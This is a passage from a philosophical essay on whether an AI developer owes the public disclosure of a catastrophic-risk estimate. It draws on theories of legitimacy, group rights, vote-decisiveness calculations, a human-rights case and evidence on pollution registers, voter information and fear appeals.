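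From this Lazar derives the publicity requirement, that those subject to power can find out whether the powerful exercise it properly and by right. Authorisation resembles consent, because both make permissible what would otherwise be wrong. Consent is doubtful when the person giving it does not know what it covers, and Lazar says the same about authorising someone to act in secret. People must also be able to withdraw their permission, which they can hardly do if they cannot tell how it is being used. He imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to deal with littering. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter but cannot prove her authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any.

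Surgeons have a reason to inform patients because they need permission to operate. That argument for disclosure failed for individual citizens, but it can work for a community, because requiring a community's permission gives no single member a veto. If the developer needs that permission, it has the same reason to inform the community.

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* casts doubt on the comparison. Citizens authorise a government to decide within certain limits, and its decisions bind even those who think them mistaken. If a policy binds regardless of its merits, citizens do not need to know its details to authorise it. They can permit policies they have never heard of, as a patient can tell a surgeon to do whatever proves necessary. But in the essay's account, this permission holds only if the decisions stay within limits that citizens have set and there are ways to hold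 the decision-makers to account. Nobody in the invented country has set a limit on catastrophic AI risk or asked the developer to choose one, so the developer cannot rely on such a general permission.

Lazar also bases an argument for publicity on equality. In his view, social relations consist partly in how the people in them understand them, so people who cannot tell whether others treat them as equals do not have equal standing. This seems too strong. A firm may pay a new employee the same as her colleagues without her knowing it. But she has no way to check, which leaves her dependent on her employer's goodwill. That weaker claim is enough for the equal-standing version, since the residents depend on the developer's goodwill in the same way.

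Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community, because unauthorised power wrongs the whole community even where the person directly affected has no complaint. Suppose a man with no legal authority sets himself up as a judge and gives a thief exactly the sentence the thief deserves. The thief may have little to complain about, but everyone else has a complaint, because they have a right to decide together who passes sentence and how.

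The political ground for disclosure differs from the individual one because it rests on a community's right to decide whether a project goes ahead. A resident who could do nothing with the developer's risk estimate, or who would even profit from the project, still belongs to that community. Her claim to the estimate as a citizen doesn't depend on whether she would benefit from knowing it.

Lazar's conclusion is weaker than a disclosure duty in that he requires only that the powerful be able to explain their decisions when asked. But outsiders cannot ask for an explanation of a test they have never heard of, so a developer has to announce at least that the test took place and what kind of danger it revealed.

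### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends a duty to explain that is owed to each individual. She begins with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. He cannot influence the rules, adjust his behaviour to them or contest a mistaken decision. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy. She argues that people's interest in having this ability is weighty enough, and the burden of providing explanations light enough, to give them a right to explanations from any hierarchical institution, public or private, that they cannot reasonably avoid.

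One of Vredenburgh's cases is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what the score meant. They need the employer's reasons as well as the result.

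Vredenburgh and Lazar differ most clearly on the Robodebt scandal, which both discuss. An automated Australian system sent people mistaken demands to repay welfare benefits. It spread each claimant's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work appeared to have earned money in periods when they had earned little or none. Vredenburgh wants the method revealed so that claimants can contest their debts. Lazar values the disclosure because it exposed a rule the government should not have been applying, and on his account Australians who had never claimed a benefit also had a right to know about it.

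Much of Vredenburgh's right does not apply to catastrophic risk. A resident cannot escape the catastrophe by following some rule more carefully, and the developer has made no decision about her in particular that she could appeal. The part that still applies protects her ability to represent her interests before others settle the rules. Vredenburgh's example is a 2017 consultation in which the US communications regulator asked the public to comment on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all data alike. Someone who does not know why the rule exists can say little of use about repealing it. Similarly, a resident who wants to comment on an AI law needs to know what the law is meant to prevent.

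So an individual right can apply to politics, and it supports telling the resident more than her private plans justified. But the right is weaker against a company than against a legislature. Vredenburgh thinks people usually have no claim to equal influence over private institutions, only an interest in having their interests taken into account. Lazar regards her argument as complementary to his, and the two are compatible.

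In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk gives a reason not to rely on explanations made for individuals. She imagines a child-protection algorithm that tells parents what they would have to change to keep their child, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. The advice helps them get what they want, but it also gives the state more power over their lives, on terms they cannot question. She prefers justifications of the whole system, which citizens can contest together. A developer that told every resident which shelter to buy would be open to the same criticism, because even if the advice were excellent, the developer alone would still decide whether to run the risk.

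### Does a developer that endangers people govern them?

Lazar applies the publicity requirement to governing power, and he defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. A court does this, and so does a social media company when it decides which posts to remove. A developer that trains a dangerous model gives the residents no orders and enforces nothing against them. When Lazar restates his thesis, he says that people must meet these standards if they use AI systems to exercise governing power. He does not say that building a risky system is an exercise of governing power.

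The smaller difficulty is that the developer is a private firm. Lazar argues that companies already govern, sometimes on behalf of states and sometimes because states have failed to act. For example, governments made online platforms responsible for removing pirated material, and the platforms protect themselves by removing more than the law requires. In his view, they are rewriting copyright law without authorisation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that private firms set and enforce rules with public effects and hold a kind of public authority that no public gave them. But these examples involve rules that other people have to live by, and the invented case seems to have no such rules.

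One response is that the developer does set a norm for how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. No law settles the question, so the developer settles it for 200 million people when it sets its internal threshold. But this stretches the meaning of "govern" a long way. The threshold binds only the developer's own staff, and by the same reasoning a factory owner who decides how often to inspect a boiler would be governing the neighbours.

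A better response is to drop the word and ask whether Lazar's reasons still apply, and they mostly do. He defines liberty to include protection from the risk of wrongful interference, and a person can lose that protection without receiving an order. His worries about equality and self-government concern people who shape the conditions of everyone else's lives, and a developer does this if its project might end those lives.

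His definition of power also answers the objection that everybody imposes risks on others. Drivers endanger one another to roughly the same degree, under traffic laws that their own legislature passed. The developer endangers everyone, and the residents cannot put it in comparable danger. Their legislature could stop the developer, but it has no reason to act if it believes the risk is 0.1%. By keeping quiet, the developer therefore helps to keep its control over the residents from being matched by any control of theirs over it.

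In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) reach a related conclusion without appealing to governing. They argue that people who face a risk against their will or without their knowledge can suffer domination, the wrong of being under the power of others. This fits the equal-standing version well because, on their account, the wrong lies in the relationship rather than in any harm that may follow.

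The authorisation version must also explain why the developer needs permission at all, since it is breaking no law and people in a free society do not usually need permission for what the law allows. Applying Lazar's argument therefore requires a further premise, that no one may expose a whole population to a serious risk of catastrophe on their own authority. This premise is plausible, since countries do not generally let a company decide by itself whether its nuclear reactor is safe enough.

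Someone who rejects the addition can still accept a more modest duty. The government certainly governs, and it allows the project to continue, so citizens can ask it to explain why. It cannot answer adequately without the developer's information. On this view, the state has the duty to explain, and the developer's part is to give the state the information it needs to do so.

Disclosure would not by itself give the developer permission to go ahead. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes transparency from democratic authorisation and argues that the authority to govern AI must lie with public institutions. Residents who learn of the 2% risk can refuse to accept it. If the developer published the figure and then went ahead despite their refusal, it would have met its duty to disclose but would still be acting without authorisation.

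### Can power be legitimate if citizens cannot tell?

Brinkmann disputes the publicity requirement. He calls legitimacy transparent if anyone with average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether a government or other institution has it, and he argues that legitimacy is not always transparent.

His direct argument is that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and people sometimes cannot recognise extreme injustice, so they sometimes cannot recognise illegitimacy. To show that injustice can be hidden, he describes Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at a prejudiced elite college. Smith's tutors are harsher with him than with others, his classmates demean him, and he eventually drops out. The dean sees only tough love and banter, and Smith himself may conclude that he lacked talent. Past societies hid much worse injustices from many of their members.

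Brinkmann's indirect argument is that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the existing order. If power could be illegitimate only when everyone could see that it was, a society that successfully disguised its injustice could not be criticised as illegitimate.

Lazar can accept much of this. Both arguments show that illegitimate power can go unnoticed, but the publicity requirement is that legitimate power must be open to checking. To refute it, Brinkmann needs a legitimate government whose citizens cannot tell that it is legitimate. He suggests a radical feminist government that is dismantling patriarchy and has a right to obedience even from sexists who cannot see that it has this right. But that government could publish its reasons, procedures and election results, and the sexists would still fail to recognise its authority because of their own prejudice. Lazar requires only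 that a reasonably competent citizen be able to work out that the government has authority.

Brinkmann has a case closer to the developer's silence, in which Anthony's country conscripts him to fight a war that is just, but for reasons that only its leading politicians and diplomats know. Brinkmann finds it morally troubling to make Anthony fight, even though he thinks that legitimacy can be hidden. A defender of disclosure can build on that reaction by arguing that secrecy may wrong the people from whom the government keeps its reasons, even if it does not make the war illegitimate. Shareholders similarly have a claim to a company's accounts even if its directors have managed it perfectly. The disclosure duty needs only this weaker claim about secrecy. A developer that has written down its estimate could publish it, whereas nobody can demand that a government reveal an injustice that it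 cannot see.

Lazar could also point out that he treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so secrecy makes power less legitimate without making it wholly illegitimate. Brinkmann replies that moves of this kind turn the demand for transparency from a strict requirement into one aim competing with others. That change weakens the theory of legitimacy, but it does little damage to the disclosure duty, which other considerations can outweigh in any case.

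If Brinkmann is right, the authorisation and equal-standing versions lose some of their force, but the instrumental version does not. He notes that his view helps instrumentalism, which is often criticised for leaving citizens unable to tell who has the right to rule. His examples also lend the instrumental version some support, because critics need more evidence to find wrongdoing when prejudice or complexity makes it hard to spot.

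### Claude Reyes v. Chile

Courts have had to decide whether people may demand public information they have no personal use for. In May 1998 Marcel Claude Reyes, director of the Chilean foundation Terram, asked the state's Foreign Investment Committee for information about the Río Cóndor project, a plan by foreign investors to log forests in Chile's far south. He wanted to assess the project's effects and to exercise what he called social control over the public bodies involved. The committee answered four of the seven sections of his request. It withheld the rest, including material on how it had checked the investors, and never gave a written reason.

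In *Case of Claude-Reyes et al. v. Chile* (2006), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Chile had violated the right to freedom of thought and expression, which includes a right to seek and receive information. Unlike the families in the Manfredonia case, who won because the information bore on where they should live, Claude Reyes did not have to show that the forest project affected him. The Court said that the state should provide such information without proof of a direct interest or personal involvement, subject to legitimate restrictions. It said the right has both an individual and a social dimension, since information given to one person can then circulate for society to examine and assess. The Court tied this to democratic control, which lets people question whether officials are doing their jobs properly.

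The political ground for disclosure has a similar structure. Any one person can make the claim, and the reason to honour it is what the public can do with the information.

Chile also argued that the information was no longer needed because the Río Cóndor project never went ahead. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought the case, replied that the information would help people judge how the committee worked in general, and that it was up to the applicants to say whether they were still interested. The Court rejected Chile's argument, holding that the social control the applicants sought, together with the nature of the information, was reason enough to answer them. It gave Chile six months to provide the missing information or issue a reasoned decision on the request.

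The same reasoning would apply to a developer that trained a dangerous model and then abandoned it. Once the danger has passed, a resident no longer needs the information to protect herself, so the individual ground for disclosure lapses. But citizens deciding how to regulate the developer's next model can still use the record of how it handled the last one.

The judgment concerns information held by the state and does not establish that a private company owes the public anything. It also concerns requests for information rather than a duty to volunteer it. The Court found no violation of this right in the case of a third applicant, Sebastián Cox Urrejola, because nobody had established what information he had requested and not received. However, much of the information Claude Reyes wanted concerned private investors, and he could claim it because a public body was supposed to have vetted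 them. A developer's test results would come closest to fitting the Court's reasoning once a regulator had received them and relied on them to let the project continue.

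## If one vote changes almost nothing, does the political ground fail for the same reason?

On the political ground, citizens have a claim to hazard information because they can pass laws together. But a single citizen cannot pass a law, just as she cannot escape the catastrophe on her own. A resident of the invented country who hears that the risk is 2% may decide to support the safety law instead of opposing it, but her vote will almost certainly not change whether it passes. If powerlessness weakens her claim as a private person, it seems to weaken her claim as a citizen just as much.

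Appealing to what citizens can do together does not obviously support the political ground. Only individual residents read reports and cast votes, and nearly all of them could truthfully say that learning the news made no difference to the outcome. If each resident's claim to be told has no weight, 200 million such claims have no weight either. So anyone who excuses the developer from telling individuals because they are powerless must apparently excuse it from telling citizens too.

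### Rational ignorance

The economist Downs (1957) used similar reasoning in *Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* to explain why most citizens know little about politics. He assumed that people gather information only as long as the expected gain outweighs the effort. A voter gains from knowing which party would serve her better only if her vote decides the election. In a large electorate, the chance of that is usually so small that even a trivial effort outweighs the expected gain, however much she would lose if the wrong party won. Downs concluded that political ignorance is a rational response to life in a large democracy rather than a sign of apathy.

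He allowed exceptions for people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. Everyone else, he argued, does best to rely on the "free" information that reaches them anyway, through small talk, the newspaper at the barber's or the car radio.

Downs also thought that this ignorance leaves most people worse off. A well-informed electorate gets better policies, and each voter enjoys them whether or not she informed herself, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to others. It is "collectively rational, but individually irrational" for citizens to become informed. Governments overcome the same problem in national defence by making everyone pay taxes. But Downs saw no way to make everyone well informed, partly because it is hard to measure how informed a person is and there is no agreed rule for how much each citizen should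 know.

Downs's argument is about whether citizens should spend time or money on finding things out. It does not follow that a company that already has the information may keep it to itself. Rational ignorance counts against a developer that waits for people to ask, because citizens with no reason to investigate will hear about the risk only if someone includes it in the information they get for free. Downs also noted that people who try to persuade voters pass on only the facts that help their own side, and a developer campaigning against the safety law would have a strong reason to do the same.

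Still, a duty to disclose needs a reason in its favor, and Downs casts doubt on the most obvious one, that the information is useful to those who receive it.

### What the estimate is worth to a legislature and a voter

The developer's estimate would lead a legislature that cares equally about all residents to pass the law instead of rejecting it. The estimate's decision value for the legislature is therefore the law's net gain at a 2% risk, which is $8,000 per resident, or $1.6 trillion in total. The same estimate had a decision value of zero for a resident deciding only whether to buy the private precaution.

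Now suppose the country puts the law to a referendum. The value of the news to a voter depends on the chance that her vote settles the result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated this chance for the 2008 American presidential election, using state forecasts from the week before. Candidates win by collecting states' electoral votes, so the researchers multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would be tied if it were. A vote was most likely to matter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where the chance was about 1 in 10 million. The national average was 1 in 60 million.

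If the chance of deciding the referendum is 1 in 10 million, a resident who switches her vote to support the law gains an expected $8,000 ÷ 10 million = $0.0008 for herself. If she valued the hour needed to study the developer's report at $20, that chance would have to be 1 in 400 to make the reading worthwhile. Downs's conclusion therefore holds for a self-interested voter even when her life is at stake. But her vote would also affect everyone else, and its expected value to all 200 million residents is $160,000.

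### Voting for other people's benefit

In *Correspondence* (1981), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a tiny chance deserves attention when the outcome would affect enough people. He cited an estimate that one vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans, voting for the better candidate was worthwhile if the average benefit of her victory to each American was more than half the burden of voting. He compared this with a nuclear engineer's attitude to accidents. It may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but most people would not call an engineer irrational for worrying about the same chance of killing a million.

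The table applies several estimates to the referendum.

| Chance that one vote decides | Expected value to the voter | Expected value to all 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (closest American states, 2008) | $0.0008 | $160,000 |
| 1 in 60 million (American average, 2008) | $0.00013 | About $27,000 |
| 1 in 100 million (Parfit's figure) | $0.00008 | $16,000 |
| 1 in 200 million (one divided by the population) | $0.00004 | $8,000 |

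These figures compare voting for the law with voting against it. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, points out that a vote is worth only half as much when compared with staying at home, because a coin toss might have settled a tied election the right way anyway. The full value applies to a resident who would otherwise have voted against the law, because changing her mind moves the margin by two votes.

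Other philosophers think the chance of deciding an election is far smaller. Barnett discusses an example from Jason Brennan in which one candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public, but a single vote for that candidate is worth a fraction of a dollar with more than 2,600 zeros after the decimal point. Brennan's model treats each of about 122 million votes as an independent coin toss with a 50.5% chance of going to the candidate. With so many tosses, the result will almost certainly be very close to 50.5%, so a tie is practically impossible. Real forecasts are much less certain, because a whole region or social class may turn out to prefer the other side.

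Barnett argues that the chance of casting a decisive vote is often at least one divided by the number of citizens. This follows if each candidate has at least a 10% chance of winning and if, when the favourite fails to win a majority, she finishes within ten percentage points of her opponent at least half the time. She must also be at least as likely to get exactly half the votes as any particular smaller share. Toby Ord's proof, discussed in statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), gives a similar minimum for elections whose result is in doubt.

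In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, Liron and Enoch (2023) dispute the assumption about exact shares. Suppose a candidate expects 52% of the vote, but 4% of the electorate follows a guru who may tell them at the last minute to switch sides. She will probably get about 52% or about 48%, and a tie is less likely than either. They don't estimate how common such elections are. But even if the chance in the invented country were a hundred times smaller than one in 200 million, a changed vote would still be worth $80 to the public. For a resident who cares about strangers as much as herself, that would justify an hour's reading, with her time valued at $20 an hour.

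So the objection is wrong about public-spirited voters in a contested referendum. Knowing the developer's estimate can change what such a voter has most reason to do, and it also protects her from doing harm by accident. A conscientious resident who believes the risk is 0.1% will vote against the law. If the developer's estimate is right, her vote costs her fellow citizens $160,000 in expectation, and she casts it because the developer withheld an estimate that would have changed her mind.

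But this reply largely turns the political ground back into an individual one. It gives each person a claim because of what she can achieve through her own choice, just as the donor had a use for the estimate because her gift would protect millions of others. A selfish resident would have no such claim. In 2008, a voter in New Mexico would have had six times as much use for the news as the average American voter. A Californian would have had very little use for it, since according to Gelman's post a tie there is much less likely than 1 in 20 million. If citizens are entitled to information because they govern together, their claims shouldn't vary with their generosity or their address.

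Counting votes one at a time also misses much of the value of telling everyone. Suppose the developer tells one resident, who cannot convince anybody else. The others still believe the risk is 0.1% and vote overwhelmingly against the law, so her vote cannot decide the result. If the developer instead tells all 200 million residents and they vote according to the figures, the law passes by a landslide, and again no single vote decides the result. In both cases, the news has practically no decision value for any individual resident, even one who cares only about the public good. Yet the country is $1.6 trillion better off in the second case. The decision value for each resident is highest when the referendum is close and almost disappears when disclosure works best.

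Adding up 200 million claims of no weight, as the objection does, is therefore a mistake. Each resident's claim seems to have no weight only because the calculation holds everyone else's vote fixed. Public disclosure changes many votes at once, so its effect is not the sum of the effects of changing each vote separately.

### What a group can do that no member can

Another way to answer the objection is to treat the group as the one that can use the information. A group has a collective ability when its members can achieve something together that none of them can achieve alone. Philosophers disagree about what kind of group can have this ability.

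On a generous view, a group can have an ability even if its members have no organisation or shared plan. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, gives the example of a mob storming the United States Capitol. No member can storm the building alone or make the others act at the right moment, but the mob can storm it. She also thinks milk buyers and sellers can standardise the price of milk, though none of them sets out to. In her view, group abilities explain such outcomes better than a list of what each person could do, because the outcome depends on how people's actions fit together and would often be the same if one person were replaced by another.

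Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, objects that an ability is something an agent can choose to exercise, and an unorganised collection of people makes no choices. Such a collection can produce a result only in the sense that smoking can cause cancer. She prefers to treat a joint ability as a relation between two or more agents, such as two people who can carry a table across a room. A state or a company is different because, according to many philosophers, its organisation makes it an agent in its own right.

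A legislature is able to pass laws on either account. It has members, an agenda and a rule for turning votes into a decision, so it can act on the developer's estimate even if no legislator holds the deciding vote. Otherwise, the objection would apply to legislators as well as voters. If having only a small chance of changing the result removed a person's claim to be informed, no member of a 500-seat parliament would have that claim, and the parliament could vote on a danger that none of its members knew about.

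Collins doubts that large unorganised groups can have obligations, even though they have abilities, because obligations require the ability to make decisions. Her doubt poses only a limited problem for the political ground, which places the duty on the developer. The developer can make decisions, and people can be owed something without being able to act, as a newborn baby is owed care. However, her argument suggests that information is actionable only for a group with some way of deciding, since a crowd that cannot decide may have no reasons as a group that the information could change.

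The harder problem is that this reply may justify telling too few people. If the legislature is the agent that can act, then the developer could apparently meet its duty by briefing legislators privately, and citizens would get a better law without hearing the estimate.

A secret briefing would not work well for long in a democracy. Voters would still think the risk was 0.1%, so legislators who passed the law would appear to have wasted $1,500 of every voter's money. Their opponents could win the next election by promising repeal. The country can keep the law in place only if enough voters know why it exists, so its collective ability to act over a longer period depends on voters as well as their representatives.

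An uninformed electorate might support the law anyway, perhaps because a popular actor endorsed it. Albertzart's discussion of luck suggests why that would not be enough. A hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once lacks the ability to hit it because he can't do it again. Citizens who don't know the risk could also pass the right law by chance, but they would be no better at choosing the next one. They can pass laws with a vote alone, but disclosure gives them the power to respond to the danger. How well real electorates use that power is an empirical question.

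Even so, collective ability explains why the electorate needs the information, but not why every citizen should have it. If the informed votes of 60% of the residents were enough to pass the law and keep it, the developer could leave the other 40% uninformed.

### The role of a citizen

A claim to information can also come from a person's role. On a jury of twelve that can convict on ten votes, two jurors can't change the verdict once the other ten have made up their minds, but the judge still lets those two hear the last witness. Their role is to judge the case, and they can't do that without the evidence. The judge does not first ask whether they are likely to reason well.

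The interests of people outside a role may justify the rights that come with it. Cruft (2021) quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz on journalists' right to protect their sources. Raz says that people consider journalists' interest in collecting information worth protecting because it serves the public. A reporter who uses a source for a dull story still has the right. Similarly, a citizen could have a claim to hazard information because everyone benefits when citizens in general are informed, even if that citizen throws the report away.

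The right to vote has the same structure. A resident's chance of deciding the referendum may be one in 200 million, yet few people think a government may take away her vote because it is so unlikely to matter. Someone who accepts that her tiny influence does not defeat her claim to vote needs a special reason to think it defeats her claim to know what she is voting on.

Her vote also achieves little for a different reason than her private precaution does. She has almost no means of protecting herself, but she does have a share in controlling the law, which is small because everyone else has an equal one. If one resident had a much greater chance of deciding the result, the others would have less say, and the referendum would be less democratic. Political equality in a large country gives each person a small share of a real power, so the size of that share can't be a reason for denying them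 what they need to use it.

Opponents can reply that roles carry only the rights that institutions or good arguments give them, and that a developer is not part of the political system as a judge is part of a court. *On citizens' right to information* (Marciel, 2023) defends a right to be well informed for everyone with a right to take part in politics, but the main duties it creates fall on journalists and the state, not on private companies. The role of citizen therefore explains who should receive the information. To show that the developer must provide it, a defender of disclosure also needs either the earlier premise that no one may impose such a risk on a whole population on their own authority, or the more modest argument from the state's duty to explain.

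The reply from roles also depends on collective ability. A juror's claim to hear the evidence would make little sense if the court had no power to reach a verdict. Likewise, citizens' role as lawmakers gives them a reason to hear about a danger that laws could reduce, but the case is less clear if no law could reduce it. In the invented country, the law would halve the risk, so the two replies support each other. The news is useful because residents can act on it collectively, and each resident should receive it, despite the small weight of her vote, because of her role as a citizen.

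### Who holds the claim?

If the developer keeps its estimate secret, it may wrong each citizen separately or the citizens as a single body. It may also break a duty that it owes to nobody in particular.

An owner who burns a great painting seems to do something wrong even if no one else had a right to see it. If the disclosure duty were like this, the developer's silence would be wrong, but no resident could complain that it had wronged her. This view fits the idea that an informed public is simply a good thing, but it fits badly with the idea that people are entitled to decide together what risks to run, because whoever holds that entitlement could complain of being wronged.

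A right can belong to a body of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* defines a group right as one that a group holds as a group and not through its members severally. A common example is a nation's right to govern itself, which the nation possesses and exercises as a whole. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz set out three conditions for a collective right:

1. The interests of human beings justify placing someone under a duty.
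2. Those interests are the interests that people have, as members of a group, in a public good, and the right is a right to that good.
3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

A public good here is one that the members share, such as clean air. The benefits of an informed electorate qualify because, as Downs argued, nobody can enjoy them separately. To test the third condition, suppose that publishing the estimate would cost the developer $50 million in lost investment. One resident's expected gain of $8,000 would not justify that cost, but the combined gain of $1.6 trillion would, so on these figures the residents have a collective right to disclosure.

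Raz's conditions suit the instrumental version of the political ground, which is based on the total benefit, better than the equal-standing version. On the equal-standing version, the developer treats each resident as an inferior when it keeps her ignorant of the danger it has put her in. Each resident then seems to have her own complaint, and it isn't obvious that the complaint becomes a right only when millions of others share it.

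Because the conditions rely on adding up interests, the size of the group matters a lot. In a country of 5,000 people facing the same choice, the total gain from the law would be $40 million, less than the developer's loss of $50 million, so the citizens would have no collective right to the estimate. This result is awkward for anyone who bases the duty on self-government, because these citizens would be in just as much danger and would have the same authority to make their own laws.

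*Group rights and shared interests* raises a related problem with Raz's approach, which puts stamp collectors on a par with nations because it treats each as a collection of individuals united only by a shared interest. The developer's investors also share an interest in keeping the estimate quiet. If only numbers and interests mattered, a large enough body of investors could have a collective right to secrecy. The political ground relies on citizens' authority to make law for the country, which investors lack.

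Raz could answer that self-government is itself an interest of great weight, and one that people do not have merely as stamp collectors or investors. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend mostly on the special standing of citizens and much less on the sum of their interests.

Individuals can also hold a right because they are members of a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a university member's right to use the library and a citizen's right to vote. These are individual rights, even though only members have them, so a university that shuts one student out of the library infringes that student's right.

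The claim to hazard information fits this pattern best. Citizens as a body are entitled to make the law on AI, and each has a claim to be told about the hazards because she belongs to that body. Similarly, shareholders can replace the directors only by voting together, yet each receives the accounts. The Inter-American Court took a similar approach when it let Marcel Claude Reyes claim information about the forest project without showing that the project affected him personally.

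Each citizen has her own claim to be told about the risk, but the claim rests on what citizens are entitled to do together, not on what she can do alone. A resident who plans to move abroad next year and never vote again still has the claim while she is a citizen. The developer can't satisfy it by telling only a minister who promises to act in everyone's interest. The minister could use the information to protect her, but she and her fellow citizens would still be unable to judge whether he had.

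## Do people act together when they are told of a shared danger?

In the invented country, residents who hear the developer's estimate pass the safety law, because the example assumes that they believe the figure and vote accordingly. Real people might never read the estimate, or might be frightened by it and do nothing. That possibility matters most for the instrumental version of the political ground, under which disclosure is justified only because informed citizens make better laws. Most of the relevant evidence concerns other dangers, especially pollution and disease.

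### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US Congress responded two years later with a law creating the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of industrial pollution. Firms that handle large quantities of listed chemicals must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much they released, and the EPA publishes the figures. This part of the law did not require anyone to pollute less. Compliance was cheap. In 2002 the EPA estimated that each report took just under 20 hours of work and cost about $1,100.

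Reported releases nevertheless fell by 44% after reporting became mandatory, and by 58% between 1988 and 2005, according to EPA figures in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a critical review of disclosure laws. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that when the data were first published in June 1989, newspaper journalists were more likely to write about firms that reported more pollution. Firms in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of publication. According to the same critical review, a later study by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the firms with the largest losses went on to report the largest cuts in pollution.

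Some of the decline came from changes in reporting rather than in pollution. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes, processes or uses more than a threshold amount. If it moves from just above the threshold to just below it, its reported releases drop to zero, although it may pollute almost as much as before. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this kind of non-reporting could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same share applied nationally, the 44% fall reported by the EPA would shrink to about 26%. Campaign material published by MapCruzin cites a survey of 50 leading facilities that had reported reductions between 1988 and 1989. Only 13 could attribute them to investment in preventing or controlling pollution.

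*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* goes further and concludes that the register did not lead firms to pollute less. It cites follow-up studies in which firms manipulated their reports or shifted toxic waste to other companies. Bennear's estimate is less damning, since it leaves at least 60% of the Massachusetts decline to be explained in other ways. Publicity could account for some of that, but so could the other pollution laws and changing markets that factories faced over the same years. The register may well have reduced pollution, especially early on, but the headline figures don't show by how much.

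Home buyers also reacted to the register. More heavily polluting industries had to start reporting in 1998, and Moulton, Sanders and Wentland found that nearby house prices fell when their figures became public in 2000. But home buyers and investors were looking after themselves, since a family can choose a house farther from the factory and a shareholder can sell. Some of the register's clearest effects thus came from people who could act alone, in ways that would not protect anyone from a catastrophe that strikes the whole country.

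### Telling voters about their politicians

Elections offer a more direct test of collective action, because the residents of the invented country would need votes to pass the safety law. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of six field trials from the Metaketa I project, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The research teams agreed on their hypotheses and measures before they saw any data, and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. They could not carry out a planned seventh trial in India.

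In the two months before an election, the researchers used flyers, text messages or videos to give randomly chosen voters facts about politicians in office. In Brazil the facts were about irregularities in municipal spending, and in Benin they were about how actively a representative took part in the National Assembly. Most of the teams had already asked voters what they believed about these politicians, so they knew whether the facts would be good or bad news. After the election, the researchers asked people whether and how they had voted.

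The pooled data covered 24,007 individual observations. Support for the incumbent appeared to rise by 0.62 percentage points after good news and by 0.36 points after bad news, although the researchers had expected bad news to cost the incumbent votes. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the information had no clear overall effect on turnout. It also did not noticeably change what voters thought of the politicians' integrity and effort, which suggests that many people never revised their opinions.

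The trials could have missed a small effect. They had an 80% chance of detecting a change in about five votes in 100, and a smaller change can still decide a close referendum. If disclosure raised support for the safety law from 48% to 51%, the law would pass. The same three-point rise would not change the result if support started at 30%.

The trials give little reason to expect the developer's estimate to have more effect than a report on a mayor's accounts just because it is twenty times the risk that residents believe they face. Dunning and colleagues found no evidence that information had a stronger effect when it differed more from what voters already believed.

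A more promising difference is that the main trials informed people privately. A voter who receives a text message about the mayor does not know whether her neighbours have received it too, so she has no reason to expect others to join her in a protest vote. When a developer publishes its estimate, everyone can see that others have been told. In three of the trials, the researchers gave some voters the information in a public setting. Good news then had a large and significant effect, though one trial accounted for much of it, and bad news still had no significant effect. In Benin, information worked better when the researchers explained why the topic mattered and encouraged coordination across villages. These findings suggest that people respond more when they expect others to respond, but the evidence comes from too few places to settle the matter.

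### Warnings with and without a remedy

Psychologists have run many experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that emphasise a danger to get people to take precautions. Researchers have long worried that people who feel threatened and helpless will stop listening, so they study two kinds of reassurance that a message can include. Response-efficacy information is reassurance that the recommended action works, for example that a vaccine prevents tetanus. Self-efficacy information is reassurance that people are able to take that action.

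*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw such a message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

Their review counted both kinds of reassurance together. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated them in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, an analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants that covered only intentions and behaviour.

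| Review | What the frightening message said | Average effect (*d*) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | The action works, people can take it, or both | 0.43 | 92 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Neither | 0.21 | 154 |
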